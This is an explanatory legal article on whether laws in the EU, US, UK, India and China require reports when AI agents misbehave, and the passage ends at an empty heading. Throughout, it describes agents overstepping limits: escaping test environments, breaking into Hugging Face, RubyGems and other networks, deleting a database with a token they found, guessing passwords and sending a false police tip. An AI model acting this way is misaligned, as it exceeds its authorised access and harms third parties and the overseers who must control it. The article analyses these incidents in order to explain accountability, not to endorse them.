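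For banks, payment institutions and similar businesses, DORA has a separate category of incident that does not require a system's security to have been compromised. An "operational or security payment-related incident" is an unplanned event that harms payment data or payment services, "whether ICT-related or not". Sending 9,000 payments twice almost certainly qualifies, though the bank would still have to apply the thresholds.

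This extra category does not apply to insurers. If an insurer's agent pays 9,000 claims twice and every system keeps running, the insurer could reasonably argue that the event did not compromise its security. So if a bank and an insurer made the same mistake with the same software, only the bank would clearly have to consider reporting it.

### Can an agent be a "malicious actor"?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. Its main requirements do not apply until December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security, including for older products. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

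The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA. According to Kennedys, an early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

Suppose an AI company is testing an agent's hacking skills, and the agent gets out of its test environment. It finds a previously unknown flaw in a commercial remote-access program and uses it to enter a haulage firm's network. The haulage firm tells the program's manufacturer about the intrusion. The manufacturer has to report the flaw as actively exploited only if a malicious actor was responsible.

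The manufacturer could argue that malice requires an intention to do wrong, which the law does not attribute to software, and that the AI company wanted only to run a test. The Act's recitals also exclude flaws that people discover without malicious intent through good-faith testing. But that exclusion is for testing meant to make a system safer for its owner and users, and the haulage firm never agreed to be tested. The exclusion fits the AI company's plan much better than the agent's actions.

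The opposing argument is that the duty exists to get dangerous flaws known and fixed before more people exploit them, and a flaw is equally dangerous whether a criminal or an agent used it first. Manufacturers also seldom know within 24 hours who an intruder is, let alone why they broke in. RubyGems did not learn for four months that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. If "malicious" describes the conduct the manufacturer can see, the agent's intrusion is malicious.

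The second reading is probably better, and in practice most manufacturers will have to act on it because an unexplained intrusion looks malicious. The wording is still ambiguous if the AI company contacts the manufacturer within hours and explains what happened. It is clear when a criminal uses an agent to attack, because the criminal is the malicious actor.

The duty to report severe incidents is a partial alternative. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it leads or could lead to malicious code entering the product or a user's systems. The first condition does not mention a malicious actor. The second concerns malicious code, and it is easier to call code malicious than to attribute a motive to the agent that wrote it. If an agent added a password-stealing component to a product's next update, the manufacturer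 would probably have to report it whether or not the agent itself was considered malicious.

Most AI agents also count as products under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), because it covers standalone software with a network connection. An agent that customers can use only as an online service may instead come under NIS2. Nannini and colleagues add that the Act may apply to code written by an agent if the code becomes part of a product. A company that sells an agent covered by the Act must report a flaw if criminals exploit it, for instance through prompt injection. If the agent deletes a customer's files without outside interference, nobody has exploited a vulnerability, so the company would have to report the failure only if it met the conditions for a severe incident.

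### American banks

The "36-hour rule", which three federal banking regulators adopted in 2021, defines a computer-security incident as an occurrence that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. The cause need not be malicious or unauthorised. In explaining the rule, the regulators mention software failures and staff errors, and give a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages as an example of an incident that banks would have to report.

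A bank must notify its regulator if the incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, one of the following:

- its ability to serve a material portion of its customers
- a business line whose failure would cause a material loss of revenue, profit or value
- operations whose failure would threaten the country's financial stability

The organisation has 36 hours to give notice after it determines that such an incident has occurred. The notification can be short, since the rule does not prescribe its contents.

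If the bank in the payment example were American, a three-hour outage at midday might well meet the first condition, depending on how many customers it affected. The American rule has no threshold of two hours or €100,000. The duplicate payments alone would raise the same doubt as under DORA, because the rule also requires harm to a system or its data and has no separate category for payments.

Companies that provide services to banks face a more precise test. They must tell a bank as soon as possible about an incident that has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, their services to it for four hours or more. If a software supplier's agent had caused the three-hour outage and the supplier never expected it to last longer, the supplier would have no duty under this rule to warn the bank, though the bank would probably notice the outage itself.

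Under its cybersecurity regulation, New York's Department of Financial Services requires the banks, insurers and other businesses it licenses to report a cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. This includes incidents at affiliates and outside suppliers. An incident must start with a "cybersecurity event", an act or attempt "to gain unauthorized access to, disrupt or misuse" an information system or the information on it. The event is reportable if it affects the business and requires a report to another government body, is reasonably likely to materially harm an important part of the business's operations, or involves ransomware in a material part of its systems.

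This wording covers accidents less clearly than the federal rule does. An act "to disrupt" a system sounds like one meant to disrupt it, whereas the payment agent was trying to complete payments. A New York bank could have to report the outage to its federal regulator and still argue that it was not a cybersecurity event under the state rule, though few banks would want to argue this to the department that licenses them. The argument would be much weaker if the agent had found and used a password it was not meant to have, as PocketOS's agent did with the token, because that looks like unauthorised access or misuse.

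### Critical infrastructure and "lawful authority"

In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It will require companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties cannot start until CISA's final rule takes effect. The proposed rule would cover organisations in 16 sectors if they are too large to count as small businesses, along with some smaller ones.

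CISA set out its proposal in the Federal Register (2024). A cyber incident must have at least one of four effects to be reportable:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access that results from a compromise of a supplier

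The effect must actually occur, so a company would not have to report an attack that its firewall blocked or an event that put its systems at imminent risk without harming them. For the first three effects, the proposal covers incidents "regardless of cause" and does not limit reporting to critical systems.

The definition of a cyber incident may not cover every accident involving an agent, because the occurrence must jeopardise information or a system "without lawful authority". Suppose a phone company's maintenance agent uses its valid login to change how calls are routed, and blocks emergency calls for two hours. CISA gives the disruption of emergency calls as an example of a serious effect on operations, so whether the company must report depends on whether the agent had lawful authority.

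The phone company could argue that the agent's access was authorised, because the company owned the network and had given the agent the login. One of CISA's examples supports the opposite view for at least some agents. In that example, an incident can be reportable if a gap in a company's access controls gives an employee unauthorised administrative access and the effects are serious enough. An agent that gives itself administrator rights is in much the same position, but it is harder to fit an agent into the definition if it misuses rights the company deliberately gave it.

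Whether a company must report also depends on what it knows about the cause. A company that is unsure must report if it reasonably believes that somebody may have acted without lawful authority. One that knows the cause must report only if somebody did act without that authority. A phone company with poor logs might suspect a hacker for three days and have to report. With good logs, it could identify its own agent as the cause in an hour and conclude that it had nothing to report. CISA wants early reports so that it can warn other companies, and a warning about this agent could also help phone companies with similar ones.

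The proposal also excludes incidents that an "entity" causes in good faith in response to a specific request from the system's owner or operator. This naturally describes a security tester hired by the company. An AI agent is not an entity, but a contractor that runs an agent is. The contractor might rely on the exclusion if its agent caused damage while doing exactly what the company requested. A general request to maintain the network probably would not be specific enough.

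CISA may have changed any of this wording. It missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and held further public meetings in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that companies at those meetings complained that the definition of a reportable incident would flood the agency with low-value reports. CISA repeatedly asked them for specific alternative wording but did not commit to changes. The other disputes the article describes are mostly about which companies the rule should cover, how much they must report within 72 hours, and overlap with other laws.

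Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. Such a review can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December. The text is not public, and the law firm Wiley says in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it is unclear how far CISA has revised the proposal.

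For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, though other organisations may do so voluntarily. On 9 November, CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form. Mascellino writes that it uses a standard framework for describing how adversaries behave and includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. None of these categories fits the phone company's agent well, although "insider threat" comes closest.

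### The United Kingdom, India and China

Under the United Kingdom's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, operators of essential services such as energy, transport and health care must report an incident within 72 hours if it significantly affects the continuity of the service. An incident is any event with an actual adverse effect on the security of network and information systems, so an agent's mistake can count. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to bring the rules closer to NIS2. As introduced, the bill would require a first notification within 24 hours and a full one within 72, and would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also cover events that are capable of causing harm, even if they have not caused any. In June 2026, the law firm Mishcon de Reya expected the updated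 rules in late 2026 or early 2027.

India has one of the shortest reporting deadlines. Directions issued in 2022 by CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, require companies and public bodies to report listed types of incident within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. The list includes unauthorised access, data leaks, and "malicious/suspicious" activities affecting systems related to artificial intelligence. The last item was written for attacks on AI systems, but it could reasonably cover an agent that starts copying files it does not need. The list less clearly covers an agent that deletes a database while using its permissions normally. Organisations must also keep their system logs for 180 days, which would help investigators reconstruct what an agent had done.

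China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They expressly cover incidents that result from human causes, software defects and equipment failures as well as attacks, so a company would gain little by arguing that its agent was not malicious. Operators must report an incident if it is serious enough, for example if it causes direct losses of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or leaks the personal information of at least a million people. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report to their sector's regulator and the police, and most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the operator must submit a full analysis of the causes, who was responsible and the lessons learned.

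## Must investors be told?

In the United States, a listed company must tell investors about its AI agent's mistake if the mistake endangers the company's own systems or data and is serious enough to matter to shareholders. It usually has no such duty when its agent breaks into somebody else's network. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when their agents did this in 2026, so the rule did not apply to them.

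Listed companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular financial reports. Item 1.05 of the form requires a company to report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which may be well after the company discovers the incident.

The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". In its 2023 release adopting the rule, the SEC lists examples of unreasonable delay, including putting off the board committee meeting that would decide and rewriting internal procedures to allow more time. The US Attorney General can postpone a report, initially for up to 30 days, if it would put national security or public safety at substantial risk.

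The SEC requires reports to cover an incident's nature, scope, timing and impact. It originally proposed that companies also state whether data had been compromised and whether they had fixed the problem. It dropped both requirements, partly because companies feared that such details would help attackers. A company could therefore properly report that an agent deleted data without explaining why.

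### Can a company's own agent cause a "cybersecurity incident"?

Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook on what companies' filings must contain, defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones, "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems". A registrant is a company that files reports with the SEC. The occurrence must also jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems or the information in them.

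In this definition, "unauthorized" describes the event, whereas many state breach laws apply the word to a person or to access. An event can therefore be unauthorised even if the agent's login was valid. The token that PocketOS's agent found permitted the deletion, but nobody at the company had authorised it. The SEC's release supports this reading, as it treats accidental occurrences as generally unauthorised even without confirmed malicious activity. It gives the example of a company that accidentally exposes its customers' data.

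A company that would rather not report could argue that a deletion differs from the SEC's example, in which outsiders could see the data. One commenter had asked the SEC about chance outages. Another wanted the rule to cover anything that materially disrupts operations, whatever the cause, but the SEC did not adopt that broader wording. The SEC's remark about accidents also appears in its explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself, so a court might not follow it.

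These arguments would probably not have helped PocketOS if it had been listed, because the definition expressly covers availability. They are stronger when somebody approved the action that went wrong. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It reported this under Item 8.01 (Other Events) of Form 8-K and said that it was not a cyberattack. CrowdStrike had meant to release the update, but not the fault in it. A company could make a similar argument if an engineer approved an agent's change to a database and the change then brought down the service.

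The definition also depends on whose systems are at risk. It includes systems that a company uses but does not own, since otherwise a company could avoid the rule by renting all its computers. Read literally, this might include a stranger's server that the company's agent has hacked and is using as a relay. But the definition also requires the system to be organised for handling the company's information in support of its operations, and a hacked server does not fit that description well. The break-in is therefore an incident for the server's owner but usually not for the company running the agent.

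The operator may still have an incident if the agent damaged the operator's own systems before reaching someone else's. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal server before they broke into Hugging Face. For a listed company, the server takeover alone would have been a cybersecurity incident. Because related occurrences count together, the company would arguably have had to consider the later break-in too when deciding whether the series was material.

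### Materiality, and a $40 million deletion

Under Supreme Court decisions that the SEC applies, information is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to care about it when deciding whether to buy or sell. The SEC refused to set a dollar threshold because an incident can do serious harm that is difficult to measure. In its release, it mentions damage to reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the possibility of lawsuits or investigations. A company in doubt should decide in favour of investors.

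Suppose a listed parcel company has annual revenue of $2 billion and profit of $200 million. On Monday 1 June 2026, its AI maintenance agent deletes the live shipment database without being asked to. Drivers have no delivery addresses for two days, and the company pays for refunds, overtime and spoiled goods. On Wednesday 10 June, its finance staff estimate the cost at $40 million.

That is only 2 percent of revenue, but it is a fifth of the year's profit and 80 percent of an average quarter's, so most shareholders would want to know. If the company decides on 10 June that the incident is material, it must report it by Tuesday 16 June, 15 days after the deletion. If insurance covered $35 million, the financial case for reporting would be much weaker, but the company would still have to consider whether customers were leaving.

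Now suppose the same company asks an agent to compare prices, and the agent guesses a password and reads a rival's confidential price list. The newspapers report it, but no customer leaves and nobody sues. The incident is embarrassing but probably not material. It could become material if the rival claimed a large sum or a major client cancelled its contract, but even then Item 1.05 would probably not apply, because the systems at risk were the rival's. If the agent had instead published emails from the parcel company's executives, the item could apply, and damage to the company's reputation alone might make the incident material.

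The people who judge whether an incident is material can only do so if they hear about it, and listed companies must have procedures for passing such information to them. In 2021 the title insurer First American paid the SEC a penalty of nearly $490,000 because its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, while the executives responsible for its public statements had not. A company risks the same failure if it treats agent misbehaviour as a misalignment problem and reports it only to its research team.

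### Alphabet and Meta

The rule does apply to Meta and to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google and Meta have both confirmed that their agents entered other companies' systems during tests. In their September survey of AI companies' disclosure duties, Merken and Scarcella mention no Form 8-K filed by either company about an agent. That is weak evidence that none exists, but neither company had much reason to file one under Item 1.05, since the known intrusions were into other companies' systems.

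The size of the largest developers makes a report even less likely. Alphabet earned more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, so a $40 million loss would be about 0.01 percent of that. A deletion that the parcel company must report within days would barely show in Alphabet's accounts. The largest developers can have quite expensive accidents with their agents before the cost alone becomes material, although a smaller accident might still matter to shareholders if it led to a major investigation or drove away customers.

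### Efforts to repeal the rule

Banking and securities groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. The petition also covers the matching requirement for foreign companies, according to the SEC docket *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Atkins, invited comments on Regulation S-K by 13 April. He said the aim was to require companies to disclose material information without compelling them to disclose anything immaterial (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*).

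Five trade associations replied on 10 April, asking the SEC to rescind both Item 1.05 and Item 106, or else to narrow them considerably and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). BCLP's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures* reports that SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying the descriptions of cybersecurity policies and governance that Item 106 requires in annual reports.

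The SEC's major disclosure proposals of 2026 have been about other subjects. In May it proposed lighter requirements for many companies whose publicly traded shares are worth less than $2 billion. Faegre Drinker's *SEC Proposes Dramatic Changes to Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) lists relief on financial statements, audits and executive pay. In November the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed changes to the executive pay rules. As of July, the definition of a cybersecurity incident was still the one from 2023, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 229.106*.

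Another proposal could delay when investors learn of some agent incidents. Paul, Weiss' *SEC proposes semiannual reporting option* (2026) explains that companies could choose to file regular reports every six months instead of every quarter. If an incident never required a Form 8-K, investors may first see signs of it in those reports, as an unexplained cost or a new warning, so they might have to wait up to three months longer.

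### Voluntary reports, and warnings about things that have already happened

A company can report an agent's misbehaviour even if it falls outside Item 1.05. It can use Item 8.01, as CrowdStrike did, or Item 7.01, which is for sharing information with all investors at once. Using Item 7.01 is not an admission that the information is material. In 2024 Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of corporate filings, encouraged companies to report incidents under Item 8.01 if they were immaterial or the company had not yet decided whether they were material.

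The anti-fraud rules apply to what a company tells investors. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that silence alone does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), but half-truths can. A haulage firm that has never discussed its agents may be able to keep quiet about an incident that no other rule requires it to disclose. An AI company is less able to do so, because it has probably told investors a good deal about how it keeps its models under control. Its executives are also barred from trading its shares while they know of a material incident that the public does not.

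Risk factors, the warnings in a company's filings about what could go wrong, are a common source of half-truths. The best precedent involves a bug in Google's social network, Google+, that let outside developers see private profile data for about three years. Google found the bug in March 2018, but the next two quarterly reports from its parent company, Alphabet, said that its risk factors had not materially changed. The press revealed the bug in October. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, reasoning that a warning that something could happen can mislead if it has already happened. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

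The court decided only that the shareholders had a plausible case, but its reasoning applies well to agents. There was no hacker and no known misuse of the data, and Google had already fixed the bug. A listed company that knows its agents have repeatedly escaped from their test environments would therefore take a risk by telling investors only that the agents "could" escape.

### Private companies and Anthropic's prospectus

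Item 1.05 applies only to companies that must file regular reports with the SEC. A company preparing to sell shares to the public must start filing them once the SEC declares its registration statement effective. Anthropic (2026) says it submitted a confidential draft of its statement on 1 June. It was therefore still private when it disclosed its agents' break-ins between July and September and the false police tip in October.

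Private companies still have to be honest with their investors, because Rule 10b-5 also covers the sale of private shares. If a startup tells a pension fund that its agents have never left their test environment when it knows that one has, it may be committing fraud. Investors may also have a contractual right to information, but the public has no right to see that information, and there is no general deadline for providing it. Merken and Scarcella add that the FTC could act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI systems, for example by concealing known weaknesses.

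A company that goes public must publish a prospectus describing its main risks. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages are about risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its risk factors total 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

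Several of these warnings are about agents. Anthropic tells investors that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It says misaligned models used inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or end up "operating outside of our intended controls". It also warns that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline, and that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) also reports a warning that the models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place.

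The warnings Nolan quotes about Anthropic's own models describe what could happen, though some of it had already happened by October. This is less of a problem for Anthropic than it was for Alphabet, because Anthropic had described the incidents on its website before the prospectus appeared. Buyers of the shares would struggle to argue that the company had hidden them. But a prospectus must meet a stricter standard than most corporate statements, since a company can be liable for a material omission from it even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

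The incidents are not clearly material to a company of Anthropic's size. One sign that they might be is that Anthropic raised its published rating for misalignment risk and attributed the increase to "recent incident disclosures", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", so an investor could reasonably read the change either way.

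### Inside information in the European Union

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a company whose shares or bonds trade on an EU market must publish, as soon as possible, any inside information that directly concerns it. Information counts as inside information if it is precise, not yet public, and likely to have a significant effect on the price of those shares or bonds. The regulation has no special category for cybersecurity, and the duty to publish does not depend on whether anybody's systems were compromised or whether an act was unauthorised.

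An agent's break-in to somebody else's network can therefore trigger this duty. If the parcel company were listed in Paris, it would not have to tell investors that it had read its rival's price list, as long as the news was unlikely to affect its share price. If its largest client threatened to leave over the story, the company would probably have to disclose the threat, though Item 1.05 would not require a report. An unexplained entry in an agent's log would usually be too vague to count as precise information.

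The company may delay publication to protect its legitimate interests if it can keep the information confidential. Since June 2026, it also may not delay if the information contradicts its latest public statement on the same subject. A developer that had recently told investors its agents could not reach the internet would therefore have trouble justifying a delay after one did.

These duties bind only companies that have sought or approved trading in the EU, so an American developer does not take them on just because a German exchange chooses to trade its shares. A European company also listed in New York must tell American investors about any material cybersecurity incident it discloses at home. The trade association SIFMA objected that this would be especially burdensome alongside the EU's rules, but the SEC replied that the company would already have prepared the information.

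## Do laws written for AI fill the gap?

Privacy, cybersecurity and securities laws cover an AI agent's mistake only when the mistake fits rules made for other purposes. A few newer laws deal with AI itself. The EU's AI Act requires some AI companies to report "serious incidents". Laws in California, New York and Illinois require the developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents".

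Laws written for AI count harm to outsiders, so they could cover an agent that breaks into another organisation's network. NIS2 and the SEC's rule mostly leave out such break-ins. But the AI laws usually require very serious harm, and few of the 2026 incidents clearly qualify. They also place most of the duties on developers, so a company that runs an agent it didn't develop seldom has to report anything under them.

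### The four harms in the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

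The definition does not depend on whether the agent had permission, whether anyone compromised data, or whose systems the agent touched. Suppose the phone company whose maintenance agent blocked emergency calls for two hours were European. If a caller died because no ambulance came, the death would make this a serious incident, even though the agent had a valid login. If nobody was harmed, it would probably not be one, because the company restored the calls, which made the disruption reversible. NIS2 does not require a disruption to be irreversible, so the company might still have to report it under that directive.

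The third harm is potentially the broadest. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, privacy and equal treatment, so almost any careless handling of customer files could breach an obligation meant to protect those rights. But under the European Commission's draft guidance, companies would have to report only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Examples include recruitment software that discriminates and credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions. The furniture retailer's incident, in which an agent read 3,000 customer files to answer one complaint, would fall well below that threshold.

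It is unclear how far "property" covers data. If it does, PocketOS's agent harmed property when it deleted the rental firms' bookings, but the company later recovered the data, which makes it harder to call the harm serious.

### High-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has two reporting duties that use this definition. The first, in *Article 73*, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams, or because it is a safety part of a regulated product such as a lift or medical device. Ordinary coding, shopping and customer service agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

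A provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

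The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. It illustrates indirect harm with an example in which an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed. The provider must report this even though the doctor chose the treatment. This reading matters for agents because without it, a provider could avoid the duty whenever an employee had approved the agent's final step, and operators often require that approval.

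It is less clear how indirect a cause can be. If an agent sends detectives a false tip and they arrest an innocent person, the tip has indirectly led to the arrest. If the detectives spend a week on the tip and so fail to prevent an unrelated assault, few people would call the assault an AI incident.

### When the high-risk duty starts

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July, does not list Article 73 among the rules it postpones, but it does postpone the part of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed by purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. The most natural reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 before December 2027, because no system will count as high-risk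 until then.

Even after those dates, the Act will generally apply to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly. A credit-scoring agent that goes on sale in 2026 and never changes much could therefore stay outside the duty for as long as lenders use it. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

Suppose a software company starts selling a recruitment agent in January 2028. A large Belgian employer uses it to rank applicants, and a human resources manager makes every final decision. On 1 March the employer discovers that the agent has been marking down anyone with a career gap of several months, which has pushed thousands of women who took maternity leave to the bottom of the list. The agent has not leaked any data or shut down any service, so neither the GDPR's breach rules nor NIS2 would require a report. Under the AI Act, this is probably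 a serious incident, since the agent indirectly led to large-scale discrimination.

The employer must tell the software company immediately. If the 15 days run from the employer's discovery, the software company must report by 16 March. If the employer waits until 10 March to tell the company, the company will have only six days to report.

Who receives the report depends on who built the underlying model. If the software company built its agent on another company's model, it reports to the Belgian authority. If OpenAI sold a recruitment agent built on its own model, it would report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The office would then pass the information to a national authority.

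### The most capable models

The second duty, in *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act, already applies. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

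Article 55 applies whether or not the system involved is high-risk. If a coding agent built on a model covered by the article causes someone's death, the model's provider must report it, even though coding agents are not on the high-risk list. The article sets no deadline in days and does not specify what a report must contain.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplies these details. Independent experts wrote this code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) with the Commission's support. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

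Commitment 9 of the code deals with serious incidents and adds a category that Article 3(49) lacks, the serious cybersecurity breach. This includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether by an outsider or by the model itself. The table compares the maximum time allowed for a first report. The code's deadlines, also set out in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

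| Harm | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of practice, most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not a separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

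The report must cover much more than a GDPR notification does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), the company must include a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role in them, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. It must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

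Signatories must also look for incidents that nobody has reported to them. They monitor news stories, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems. A developer that followed this commitment closely might have seen RubyGems' public announcement of an attack in May 2026 and checked whether its own agents were responsible. (The code also mentions near misses, though it treats them differently from serious incidents.)

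The Commission has published a template for these reports. According to Act legal, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies that are unsure whether to report more willing to do so, although a detailed account of a security failure could still hurt them in a later lawsuit.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that similar ones in the future may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the Act required the report OpenAI filed. The disagreement is about both the kind of harm and the fact that the agents were taking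 part in a test.

The break-in does not fit easily into any of the four harms. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure suffered irreversible disruption, and there is no sign of large-scale interference with anyone's rights. The closest match is serious harm to property, but copied code and the staff time spent replacing credentials may not count as harm to property at all.

The code of practice fits much better. The agents carried out a cyberattack, which the code lists as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

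That doesn't settle what the Act requires, because a voluntary code cannot add a fifth harm to a legal definition. A signatory that ignores Commitment 9 may no longer be able to rely on the code as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office would still have to show that it had broken Article 55. The gap matters more for Meta, whose models also entered another company's systems during a test. Meta must comply with Article 55 but never promised to report cybersecurity breaches under the code.

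The other difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI's agents were taking an internal hacking test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach.

The exemption seems to cover at most part of the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one, and describes only the second as unreleased. If Sol was already on the European market, using it in a test would not turn it back into a prototype. OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's safeguards for the test, but under the code, a version without safeguards is still a version of the same model,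 and a developer's own use of a model counts as "use".

The argument for a duty to report is weaker for the unreleased model. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development", which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happened before release. But a developer could reply that this requirement covers only the development of models it later sells, and that the separate paragraph on incidents doesn't mention development. The code's broad definitions don't help much because they apply only to models that already fall under the Act.

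OpenAI probably had to report the incident if Sol was on the market and the harm to Hugging Face was serious enough, but both conditions are open to argument. The case for a duty to report would be much weaker if an unreleased model had acted alone. This is odd because developers usually test their most capable models before release and with fewer safeguards.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. On 18 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the office knew about the RubyGems attack and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report on it.

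OpenAI called the agents' tasks benign and said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If it believed this, it had no reason to think it owed a report. But if the evidence researchers published on 11 September made OpenAI aware that its models were involved in a serious breach, the code's five-day reporting deadline was 16 September. The code allows a company to file a first report before finishing its analysis, so uncertainty about the details is a poor reason to wait.

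Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the German wiki episode, although the Commission has confirmed receiving a report about it. OpenAI may have sent the report only after the story broke. The wiki episode fits the Act's definition least well of the three incidents, because unwanted edits to pages that anybody could change are neither a cybersecurity breach nor, on any ordinary reading, one of the four harms.

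Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, because the company reported only what seems to be its most serious known incident. A narrow interpretation is probably correct for the wiki, but it is harder to defend for RubyGems, where the agents tried to get users' keys.

### What the AI Office did

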